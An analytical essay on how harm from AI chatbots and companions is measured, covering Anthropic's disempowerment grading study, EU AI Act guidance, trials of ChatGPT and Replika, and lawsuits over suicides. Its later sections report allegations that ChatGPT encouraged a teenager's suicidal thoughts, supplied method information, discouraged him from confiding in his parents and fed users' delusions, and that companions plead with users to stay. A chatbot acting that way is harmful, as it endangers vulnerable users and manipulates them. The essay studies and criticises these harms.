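The grading instructions separate mild from severe attachment by the user's sense of self. Mildly attached users keep "an independent sense of self-worth and identity", while in severe cases these have become "fundamentally enmeshed with AI interaction". But the instructions also list declarations of love and treating the AI as a romantic partner as signs of severe attachment. A woman who calls Claude her boyfriend, sees her friends every weekend and does well at work could therefore be graded as severely attached, although the instructions count other relationships as evidence for a lower grade. One example of moderate attachment is a user who has a bad day, wishes they could talk to the AI and smiles at the thought, which a widower awake at one in the morning might easily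 do.

Functional impairment falls under a separate scale, reliance and dependency, where "severe" means that the user cannot function without the AI. Separating attachment from dependency is sensible, because people can love something without needing it to get through the day. It also means that a user's attachment can be graded "severe" even if they have lost no sleep, work or friends.

The boundaries between levels came partly from one researcher's opinions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 invented examples, asked the researcher to grade them, and continued until it judged the boundary clear enough. This is a reasonable way to make a vague standard explicit, but another researcher might have set the boundaries differently.

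### Checking the grader against a person

One person labelled 50 English-language conversations on all seven scales, which gave 350 ratings to compare with Opus 4.5's. The model chose the same level in 260 cases (74.3%) and came within one level in 337 (96.3%). The paper's main text emphasises the second figure, but coming within one level is a lenient test when there are only four levels. A program that answered "mild" every time would come within one level of every label except severe.

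Neither figure corrects for chance agreement, and correcting for it can make a large difference. In *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), for example, coders agreed on whether a person was romantically attached to an AI in 91.4% of cases, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.64. The Claude study also had a single labeller, so how often two people would have agreed is unknown. The model does about as well as a person if two careful readers would match 75% of the time, but much worse if they would match 95% of the time.

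The study's results include some clear mistakes. Under the instructions, a user who makes Claude call them "Master" shows no authority projection, because the user is claiming the higher position. Yet this pattern was the second most common among conversations the model graded moderate or severe for authority projection. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge the error and warn against treating their rates as precise.

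### How common each level was

The rates below come from Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026), the company's summary of the study. They are shares of conversations, not of users.

| Scale | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion potential | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,000 |
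| Action distortion potential | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 330 |
| Attachment | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,800 |

Disempowerment potential was much more common in personal conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential on at least one of the three scales, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of the sample. Most conversations on a companion app are personal, so its rates could be much higher than Claude's. Sharma and colleagues expect rates to vary substantially between providers.

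The rarest grades are also the least certain. Opus 4.5 found severe reality distortion potential in 0.076% of the sample, or about 1,140 conversations. If it wrongly gave that grade to 1% of the 110,233 conversations it read, it would have produced about 1,100 false cases, nearly the whole total. A check on 50 conversations is too small to rule this out, because a 1% error rate would more often than not produce no errors in a sample of that size. In a separate test, the first model also made errors in the other direction, discarding about 12% of the conversations that Opus 4.5 would have graded moderate or severe on at least one scale.

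Disempowerment potential was more common in conversations with higher levels of the amplifying factors. The team expected this, but part of the association follows from how they wrote the grading instructions. A mental health crisis raises the grade for reality distortion potential and is also evidence of vulnerability. Being unable to get through basic activities without the AI is an example of severe action distortion potential and would also count as severe dependency. The same model assigned both grades from the same transcript, so one misreading could raise both. The association is therefore weak evidence that attachment or dependency leads to disempowerment.

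### How users rated these conversations

Claude users can rate a reply thumbs up or thumbs down, which sends the conversation to Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues graded 563,612 of these rated conversations, from October 2024 to November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were positive, and on each of the three scales the share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential.

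People may like being agreed with and told what to do, which is probably part of the explanation. But people choose which conversations to rate, and the comparison pools ratings from a whole year. The share of positive ratings rose from 75.7% in the first month to 83.7% a year later, while disempowerment potential became more common. Conversations with such potential therefore came disproportionately from months when all ratings were higher, which could raise their share of positive ratings by up to about four percentage points even if users had no preference for them.

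The researchers also looked for *actualised* disempowerment, meaning signs in the transcript that the potential had become real. Ratings fell below average when users had acted on Claude's advice against their own values, which Anthropic describes as a reversal of the earlier pattern. This is unsurprising, because a conversation counted as actualised action distortion only if the user expressed regret or something close to it. The result for reality distortion is more informative because that category did not require regret. Users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations more favourably than average, so a company that relied on ratings to find such cases would miss them.

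Ratings matter partly because companies train their models on human preferences. The team tested a *preference model*, a program that scores possible replies during training, on 360 invented prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers. Choosing the replies it scored highest barely changed the share of disempowering answers. This suggests that Anthropic's training neither strongly encouraged nor reliably discouraged such answers.

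### Why potential is not harm

A transcript shows what a user typed and what Claude replied, but it leaves out most of what makes the user's life go well or badly. Sharma and colleagues compare Claude with a doctor, who controls access to medicines and shapes how patients understand their own health. The doctor could therefore disempower patients, but whether that happens depends on whether the doctor acts in the patient's best interest, as the patient sees it.

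If the lonely man asks Claude to write to his sister, gives no substantive input, and sends the message unchanged, the instructions allow the conversation to be graded as having moderate action distortion potential. That grade doesn't establish that he was disempowered, which depends on whether the message expressed what he valued, or that he was harmed, which depends on what followed. The message may have led his sister to come to dinner. The reverse can also happen, as with the Replika screenshots. Friendly, accurate chats would get low grades even if he stopped seeing his sister altogether.

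The researchers found actualised reality distortion in 0.048% of the main sample, actualised action distortion in 0.018%, and no actualised value judgement distortion. They think these figures are probably lower bounds, because someone who regrets a message may never return to tell Claude. But the figures could also be too high. To identify actualised reality distortion, the grader has to decide that a belief is false, often from one side of a story. For example, a woman who concludes with Claude's encouragement that her husband is abusive may be right. The researchers had only a few confirmed examples on which to test this part of the grading.

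Studies of people's lives can detect effects that a transcript grader would miss. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that two weeks without AI made ChatGPT users slightly less lonely than a control group, although 84.4% of participants had used AI mostly for productivity. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) surveyed 2,192 users in March and 624 of them again in September, according to Faisal's *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (2026). How people approached AI was more closely linked to their wellbeing than how much they used Claude. The link could run either way, since people who are doing well may find it easier to use AI deliberately.

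### "Significant harm" in the EU's AI Act

Regulators also have to judge how serious a harm is. Article 5 of the AI Act bans systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how to interpret the ban. The law firm Arthur Cox lists the guidelines' considerations for deciding whether a harm is significant, and most have some counterpart in the Claude study.

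| Consideration in the guidelines | Treatment in the Claude study |
|---|---|
| Severity | A grade for each conversation |
| Context and cumulative effects | Considered within a conversation, but not across conversations |
| Scale and intensity | Scale appears separately, as the share of conversations; intensity affects the grade |
| Vulnerability of the people affected | A separate scale, though signs of vulnerability can also raise other grades |
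| Duration and reversibility | Not measured |

The list in the Commission's guidelines is better suited than the Claude scale to describing harm in a person's life. Two weeks of bad sleep and a lost career differ mainly in how long they last and whether the person can recover, and a single conversation shows neither duration nor recovery. The Claude scale is easier to apply consistently because it has defined levels and worked examples. The Commission's list has no levels, and it does not specify how vulnerable a person must be for a brief harm to count as significant, or how many people must be affected for a mild one to count.

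A severe grade would not by itself show that Claude had broken Article 5, because a breach also requires a prohibited technique. Anthropic argues that users in the study were not passively manipulated, because they asked for the advice and usually accepted it with little resistance. That defence would be harder to make for a companion that pleads with users to stay.

The Commission recommends judging each case in context and with precaution, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. It leaves enforcement mainly to national authorities, which can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover. About a year after the guidelines appeared, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any enforcement of the bans. There were therefore no decisions to show how an authority would weigh a rare, severe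 harm against a common, mild one.

### Weighing severity against prevalence

Suppose a companion app causes a mild harm, such as a few weeks of low mood, to 1 user in 100, and a severe harm, such as a breakdown, to 1 in 10,000. Among a million users, 10,000 suffer the mild harm and 100 suffer the severe one. The company can fix only one of these problems this year. The severe harm adds up to more total harm only if it is more than 100 times as bad for each person, so only then should the company fix it first.

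On an ordered scale, the codes 1 for mild and 3 for severe show only that severe harm is worse, not by how much. If the company treats the codes as quantities, severe harm counts as three times as bad as mild harm, so 10,000 mild cases total 10,000 and 100 severe cases total 300. If it changes the code for severe to 1,000, the order of the levels stays the same, but the severe cases now total 100,000, more than the mild ones. The transcripts give no reason to prefer either set of codes, and a more accurate grader would not help the company choose.

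The same problem arises with the study's real figures. Mild cases outnumber severe ones by about 8 to 1 for attachment, 22 to 1 for reality distortion potential and 128 to 1 for action distortion potential. If a severe case is always 50 times as bad as a mild one, severe cases are the greater concern overall for reality distortion potential, but mild cases are for action distortion potential. This weighting also assumes that "severe" is equally bad on every scale, which the study does not try to establish.

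Counting the conversations above a threshold still involves a choice about how to weight severity. The 8% figure for relationships and lifestyle counts moderate and severe cases equally and leaves out mild ones. For action distortion potential, there are about 53 moderate cases for every severe one, so a combined count would hardly change if the severe cases doubled.

Health researchers get such numbers from surveys. The Global Burden of Disease study, which compares the damage done by different illnesses, asked members of the public which of two described people was healthier, and used the answers to place conditions on a scale from 0 (full health) to 1 (equivalent to death). Severe depression scores about 0.66, between four and five times the score for mild depression, which is about 0.15. If the harms in the example were mild and severe depression of equal duration, the mild one would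 rank first by a factor of more than 20.

Counting duration can reverse that result. Four weeks of mild depression amount to about 0.01 years of lost health, while a sixteen-year-old who dies by suicide loses sixty years or more. By this measure the death is over 5,000 times as bad, and at a rate of 1 in 10,000 it far outweighs the low mood. A scale that omits duration and reversibility therefore leaves out much of what determines how much worse one harm is than another.

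Some philosophers would reject adding up harms across people. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines a man receiving painful electric shocks in a television station during a World Cup match. Rescuing him at once would interrupt the broadcast, and Scanlon argues that we should do it however many people are watching. On this view, preventing a suicide takes priority over sparing any number of people a few weeks of low mood. The view is harder to accept when the smaller harm is more serious. If ten thousand people would each lose a close friendship, they surely have some claim to help, even when one other person would suffer a somewhat worse loss.

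Companies therefore have to choose the ratio for their own safeguards, or decide that adding up is the wrong method. For the law, that decision belongs to legislators, enforcement authorities and, on appeal, the courts. Researchers can inform the choice by measuring how long harms last and asking users how they would compare them. Anthropic, for example, has to decide whether its next safeguard should target the 1 in 47 conversations with mild action distortion potential or the 1 in 6,000 with severe potential. If it published the ratio it used, users could dispute it.

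## Measuring effects on users: the four-week ChatGPT trial and its successors

Transcripts cannot show whether the lonely man would have been better off without his companion, but a randomised trial comes closer to an answer. Researchers randomly assign people to groups and give each group something different. With enough people, the groups start out alike on average, even in ways that nobody measured, so a later difference between them probably comes from what the researchers gave them. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports such a trial of ChatGPT, run by a team from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI.

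### Nine ways to use ChatGPT

The 981 participants had an average age of 40, and each agreed to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The trial randomly assigned them to nine groups, which combined three modes of conversation with three kinds of topic. Participants either typed, spoke to a "neutral" voice with a professional manner, or spoke to an "engaging" voice with more expressive intonation and more responsive replies. Some could discuss anything, while others received a personal prompt each day, such as a request for help reflecting on what they were grateful for, or a non-personal one, such as a question about how historical events had shaped modern technology.

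About 72% of participants had never tried a companion app such as Replika or Character.AI. Participants used ChatGPT for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes. The trial therefore tested light use of a general-purpose assistant, and talking to a companion for three hours a night is far outside the range it covered.

Fang and colleagues measured four outcomes by questionnaire.

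| Outcome | Scale | What the questions cover |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | How often statements such as "I lack companionship" apply |
| Socialising | 0 to 5 | Contact with family and friends, such as how many relatives the person sees or hears from at least once a month |
| Emotional dependence | 1 to 5 | Distress at being apart from the chatbot, and a feeling of needing it |
| Problematic use | 1 to 5 | Excessive or compulsive use that damages health or social life |

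The socialising scale mostly measures how many people participants have contact with, not how much time they spend with them. A participant who starts seeing his sister once a month instead of every Sunday would give the same answer to the question about relatives. The team also did not measure dependence and problematic use until participants had been chatting for a week, so the results exclude any rise during that week. Both scores were low, averaging 1.45 and 1.20 respectively, where 1 is the minimum.

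### What chance assigned and what users chose

The team analysed the results with regression, which estimates how an outcome differs between people who differ in one respect but match on everything else in the model. The outcome was each person's week-four score, and the model accounted for their starting score, age, gender and daily minutes of use. The table gives the main coefficients. A dash means the team reported no significant difference, so chance could easily explain any difference they found.

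| Comparison | Loneliness | Socialising | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | −0.04 | – | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice instead of text | −0.03 | – | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal instead of open-ended topics | 0.03 | – | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| More time per day | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

On these figures, voice looks slightly better than text, but the differences are small. A difference of 0.04 on the loneliness scale is less than a tenth of participants' initial standard deviation of 0.77. The differences are also less reliable than they seem, because the model compares people who used ChatGPT for the same length of time, which undoes part of the randomisation. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day and users of the engaging voice averaged 6.16, so someone who spent six minutes a day was keener than most text users but about average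 for the engaging voice. If keener users tend to be lonelier, the model compares unusually lonely text users with ordinary voice users, making voice look helpful even if it has no effect.

The same problem could explain why personal topics seemed to make people lonelier, since participants with open-ended topics talked the longest. It would not explain why personal topics were associated with lower dependence. However, the abstract of the revised paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions on the four outcomes. The differences the first version described between voice and text are therefore a poor basis for a design rule.

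The finding that remained after the revision is that people who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. But the trial did not assign this extra time, and a lonely man may talk for longer because he is lonely. Adjusting for his loneliness at the start removes part of this problem, but does not account for changes during the month. If his sister moves abroad in week two, he may become lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more, and the regression will link the two although neither caused the other. The link with dependence is even harder to interpret, because people who feel they need something will naturally use it more.

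The trial provides a weak test of whether extra time with the chatbot is harmful. Participants randomly assigned the engaging voice used the chatbot about 40% more each day than those assigned text. If time on the chatbot did serious damage, their outcomes should have been worse, but they did not differ significantly from the text group's. The test is weak because the increase was less than two minutes a day and because a voice changes more about a conversation than its length.

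### Why the trial cannot judge chatbot use itself

Average loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the four weeks, with a coefficient of −0.02 for each. Fang and colleagues warn against attributing either change to ChatGPT, because all nine groups used it, with no chatbot-free group for comparison, and holidays or the season could have caused both changes.

The lack of a group that did not use ChatGPT also limits what the revised result can establish. Suppose that five minutes of ChatGPT a day made every participant lonelier by the same small amount, whether they typed or spoke and whatever they discussed. Comparisons between the nine groups would then have shown no difference. The absence of differences between versions of ChatGPT is therefore compatible with all of them being harmful, beneficial or without effect. On the comparative account of harm, the trial can show whether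 using voice harmed participants more than using text, but not whether ChatGPT harmed them.

### The heaviest users of ChatGPT

A second study, run alongside the trial, looked at people using ChatGPT of their own accord. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used software to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional signs, such as expressions of loneliness or requests for support, without anyone reading the text. It compared random users of Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's spoken version, with "power users", who had ranked among the top 1,000 users by voice messages on at least one day.

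Power users generally showed more emotional signs, and a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share. The donated companion chats in the Taxonomy of Relational Risks were similarly lopsided. The survey differences were much smaller. Among 4,076 respondents to a pop-up questionnaire, power users were only slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and slightly more distressed by changes to its voice or personality. A minority in both groups saw it as a friend.

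In an earlier set of about 400,000 conversations, Phang and colleagues found most of the signs three to ten times as often in voice as in text. Users chose whether to speak or type, so the difference may reflect what people prefer to discuss aloud, such as a divorce, rather than an effect of voice. When the trial assigned people to voice or text at random, their loneliness and dependence did not differ significantly. The logs are useful for finding the people a safeguard should reach first, but they don't establish that heavy use caused their difficulties.

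### Replika against word games

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) included a group that did not use a chatbot, which the ChatGPT trial lacked. Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games from *The New York Times*, including Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Participants uploaded screenshots as proof and did their assigned activity on an average of 6.6 days a week. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health (a scale that includes a sense of belonging) or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

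This result is stronger evidence against large effects than against small ones. By a common rule of thumb, a trial needs about 16/*d*² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations. With 78 people in the Replika group and 77 in the other, the smallest difference this trial had an 80% chance of detecting was about 0.45 standard deviations, which is a substantial effect for ten minutes a day. Replika could have made people somewhat more or less lonely without the trial detecting it.

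One difference was that the Replika group expressed more desire for company and support after one week and after two, scoring about 1.95 on a five-point scale compared with about 1.5 for the players. By day 21 the gap was no longer significant. It is unclear whether the increased desire was good or bad for them. A person who agrees with "I want or need someone to talk to right now" may be about to phone a friend, or may have found that Replika left the need unmet.

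Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships, which Guingrich and Graziano describe as a possible cause for concern. Yet the effects these people reported were mostly positive. By day 21, the correlation between seeing Replika as humanlike and reporting a benefit was 0.71. Participants' social health scores showed no such correlation. They may have noticed an improvement that their scores did not reflect, or they may have liked Replika and assumed it was helping.

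The researchers also checked four weeks later who was still chatting or playing. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026), a review by a Harvard Business School researcher, reports that the word games were more habit-forming than Replika. This is evidence against the idea that companions are habit-forming for almost anyone who tries them. It is weaker evidence about people who seek companions out, because these participants were assigned to use Replika. Wordle is also a tough comparison because it offers a new puzzle every day, and few people would say it harms its players.

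By contrast, attachment rose sharply in a five-week study. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) asked 89 people to have emotional and social conversations with ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi for ten minutes a day, while 60 others used AI and the internet as usual. Attachment to AI rose by 33 percentage points in the first group. But the instructions for that group suggested trying to build a friendship with the AI as one activity. The groups' ratings also weren't directly comparable, because the first group rated the assistant they had been using, while the others rated AI in general. The study suggests that ordinary adults can become attached to a general-purpose assistant within weeks if someone encourages them to try.

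The earlier finding that ChatGPT users became slightly less lonely after two weeks without AI does not necessarily contradict the Replika trial. Stopping an established habit is different from starting a new one, and most of those users had mainly used AI for help with work.

### The evidence of benefit

The clearest evidence that companions help concerns the minutes after a conversation. In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, summarised in his review, people felt less lonely after talking to an AI companion. This helped more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to a task-focused assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger, seemingly mainly because people felt heard. Over a week of daily use, people felt relief after each conversation, but the effect did not build up from day to day.

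These experiments randomised what people did, so they support a causal claim at least as well as any study of harm discussed here. The benefit also matters even though it fades. A widower who feels less alone at one in the morning has gained something, even if his loneliness score is the same a month later. The experiments do not show whether anything else in his life changes.

A six-week trial by Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) suggests that some benefits can last longer. College students at several institutions who were given a wellness-oriented companion reported better well-being, less loneliness and a stronger connection to their university than students who were not. De Freitas, who also worked on this trial, sees the stronger connection as an early sign that a companion can help people turn outwards. The comparison group received nothing, so part of the improvement may have come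 from joining a programme and expecting it to work. A wellness app also has a different purpose from a product that earns money by keeping people talking. In *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 sources and found the strongest evidence of benefit for therapeutic chatbots over short periods. In their judgement, evidence that open-ended companions reduce loneliness over long periods is still emerging.

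Some users report far larger benefits. In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 volunteered that it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. The survey had no comparison group, so it cannot show what would have happened to them without Replika. Many reports of harm have the same limitation, and it would be inconsistent to count only the reports of harm or only those of benefit.

Companions do less well when the alternative is a person who stays in touch. Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) assigned some people to text a supportive chatbot every day and others to text a randomly chosen human peer, and the peer reduced loneliness more. De Freitas points out that the human pairs had briefly met face to face beforehand, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. Meeting beforehand gave the peers an advantage, but one that human contact often has. On this evidence, a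 university that wants to help lonely first-year students should probably try introducing them to each other before buying them a chatbot.

### Whether loneliness or companion use comes first

Most of these trials lasted no more than a few weeks. Two studies followed people for about a year but did not randomise them. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times. Repeated surveys let researchers check whether changes in companion use come before or after changes in loneliness.

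The results depended on how social connection was measured. With a single question about emotional isolation, increased social use of chatbots predicted increased loneliness. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict how connected they felt later. In *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, from the Association for Psychological Science, Elizabeth Dunn describes a possible loop in which lonelier people turn to AI for companionship and then feel lonelier. The evidence for the first half of the loop is more convincing. The evidence for the second half comes mainly from the single question, which may detect changes in feeling that the more stable measure misses, or may simply be noisier.

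Knowing which event came first helps identify a cause, but does not prove it. A man whose marriage is failing may start confiding in a chatbot in March, move out in May and report more loneliness in June. The failing marriage would explain both the chatbot use and the loneliness.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind the Replika screenshots, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the app intensively at the start tended to still do so at the second survey (standardised coefficient 0.43). Intensive use at the start had no significant direct link with well-being a year later. Intensive use at the second survey was associated with lower well-being, and the researchers attribute most of this to less time with other people in person.

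Their estimate is the product of two associations. A person one standard deviation higher in intensity of use spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others, and a person one standard deviation higher in time with others had well-being about 0.14 standard deviations higher. The estimated loss of well-being through reduced time with others is therefore about 0.02 standard deviations. This average loss is tiny, but a few people could still lose a great deal.

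The researchers call this route displacement, meaning that the companion takes the place of human contact. This is plausible, but the data fit equally well with people turning to companions because they already have little contact. The analysis took companion use, time with people and well-being from the same follow-up survey and used no starting measure of time with people, so it cannot show that anyone's contact fell. For example, a woman who moves to a city where she knows nobody may turn to Character.AI to fill her evenings. She would have high use, little contact and low well-being, even though the app had not reduced her time with people.

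### Changes in what Replika users write

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, looked for effects of using Replika in people's Reddit posts. They found 3,451 Reddit users who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep", and collected what each had posted in the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika forum. They matched these users with similar Reddit users from three groups: those who discussed chatbots such as ChatGPT, those who discussed voice assistants such as Alexa, and those who did not post about AI assistants.

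The method compares the changes in the two groups. In an invented example, if the share of posts expressing loneliness rose from 2% to 5% among Replika users and from 2% to 3% among the matched group, the estimated effect would be two percentage points. The calculation removes stable differences between the groups and anything that affected everyone on Reddit. It gives the true effect only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without Replika.

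Replika users wrote more about other people and expressed more grief, which Yuan and colleagues count among the more favourable changes. But the users also wrote more in language associated with loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. The assumption of equal change is doubtful here, because people often have a reason to start using a companion. Someone whose partner has just died may install Replika and write about grief in the same month, and matching users on their earlier posts cannot correct for a death that happened later. Replika also removed erotic role-play in February 2023, near the start of the collection period, which may account for some of the sadness. Joining a forum about companions may also have prompted some users to write about loneliness they already felt.

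In interviews with 18 users, the same researchers heard that companions gave people validation and a place to rehearse social situations, but also led to over-reliance and withdrawal. The sample is too small to show whether the benefits or the harms are more common, but the interviews suggest that companions don't affect every user in the same way.

### How conflicting results can all be right

Suppose the lonely man rates his loneliness at 7 out of 10 on a typical evening, and talking to his companion lowers it to 5 for an hour. An experiment that measures his loneliness straight afterwards finds a two-point benefit. Suppose also that without the companion he would have gone back to having dinner with his sister, and that this would have lowered his typical evening to 6 by the end of the year. A year-long comparison then finds that the companion left him one point lonelier than he would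 have been, and both findings are correct.

How helpful a companion appears also depends on what it is compared with. A companion has been better than YouTube at relieving loneliness in the moment, no different from word games over three weeks, and worse than a peer who texts every day. Which comparison matters depends on what people would otherwise do. For the many young people who scroll when lonely, YouTube is probably a more realistic alternative than a new friend. A public body choosing between funding chatbots and befriending schemes has reason to care more about the comparison with a peer.

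An average can hide opposite effects on different users. Suppose 90 out of 100 users become 0.1 points less lonely and the other 10 become 0.9 points lonelier. The average change is zero, so a trial that reports only averages would find no effect, while a study of those 10 would find serious harm. There are some signs of such differences. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes research in which users with few social ties who sought emotional support from companions had lower well-being. This is a reason to study the group more closely, but it doesn't show that companions harmed them, because they may have been worse off to begin with.

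The choice of outcome matters just as much. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) analysed a survey of 467 people who used AI socially and sorted them by how close they felt to it. The closer they felt, the more the AI met their need for care and belonging, but closeness was only weakly linked to how lonely they were in general. A man can feel cared for by his companion and still have nobody to drive him to hospital. Whether he is doing well depends partly on how much weight one gives to each of these, and a better questionnaire would not remove that choice.

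Some of the conflict may also come from error, since several of these studies are small and most rely on self-reports. But the results so far could all be correct. Together, they make it fairly certain that many people get short-term relief, and unlikely that a few minutes of use a day causes large harm on average. They are much less informative about people who talk for hours, whom researchers have mostly observed rather than studied in experiments.

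### A trial that would separate the explanations

The largest gap is the effect of time spent with a companion, so the most useful trial would randomise it. Researchers would find it hard to justify assigning people to three hours a night if they suspect this is harmful, but they could recruit people who already use a companion heavily and ask a random half to keep to 20 minutes a day for a year. A further group could keep to the same limit and also have regular contact with a human peer, which would show whether people need a replacement for the companion or only need to use it less.

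The explanations predict different results. If companions displace human contact, people given the time limit should see more of their friends and become less lonely. If loneliness drives companion use and companions have little effect on it, their loneliness should stay about the same. If companions comfort people, they should feel worse, at least on evenings when they run out of time. Researchers would need to measure loneliness both just after conversations and at other times, and to record meetings with other people in a diary, starting before the trial. They should also decide in advance to analyse people with few friends separately, because the harm may be concentrated among them.

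Such a trial would need about 1,600 people per group to detect an average difference of a tenth of a standard deviation, according to the rule of thumb. That is roughly 20 times as many as used Replika in the word-game trial, though good baseline measurements would reduce the number. A companion company could recruit enough people in a week and enforce the limit in software, but it would also have to find out whether people who reached the limit on its app continued talking on another.

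## Deaths and delusions: what case reports and lawsuits can show

The most serious harms that people attribute to chatbots are suicide, killing and psychosis (a loss of touch with reality). Trials can't settle whether chatbots cause them. No ethics committee would let researchers expose people to a chatbot to see whether they became suicidal, and suicide is too rare to study in an ordinary trial. At the worldwide rate of about nine suicides per 100,000 people a year, there would probably be none in a year-long trial with 1,600 people per group. The evidence comes from lawsuits, news reports, medical case reports and patient records.

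### Garcia and Raine

Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that he died as a result of extensive and deeply intimate conversations with Character.AI's chatbots, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the chatbot's output was constitutionally protected speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed and declined to rule, at that stage, that the output was speech. A judge deciding such a request assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks only whether the law would then provide a remedy, so the ruling was not a finding that the chatbot caused Sewell's death.

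The parties later settled, so no court made a finding on the cause. The settlement is weak evidence either way, because a company may settle when it expects to lose or when it wants to avoid a long and embarrassing trial. In October 2026 Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection, citing legal and regulatory difficulties among its reasons, and began looking for a buyer.

*Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide that April. His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and dissuaded him from confiding in them. They are suing for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which can make a manufacturer liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died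 by Suicide* (2025), they also allege that OpenAI could block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use that technology for conversations about self-harm.

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a list of safeguards that it hoped to improve. In a court filing that November, it denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It argued that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used ChatGPT, that he had evaded its safeguards in breach of the terms of use, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both sides could be describing the transcripts accurately. A chatbot can direct someone to seek help 100 times and still make matters worse in its other replies, so much of the dispute depends on what effect those replies had.

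The Raines' case is one of twelve that a San Francisco court coordinated in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that the judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August. The litigation is still at an early stage, and the court has not yet tried the question of causation. The plaintiffs' lawyers described eight of the cases in a motion, and five of these involve deaths. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) gives the ages of the dead as 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, so safeguards that applied only to minors would not have covered three of the five.

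Rulings in such cases can sound more significant than they are. The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case. But OpenAI had argued for dismissal because the family had also sued in a state court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, so the judge was not deciding whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths.

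### The eight states' lawsuits

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Florida had brought a similar case in June. The states mainly allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They also allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion, and that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and coached some users to hurt themselves or others. They want penalties, damages and court orders to change how ChatGPT works (Stanciuc, 2026, *'OpenAI is hurting kids'*).

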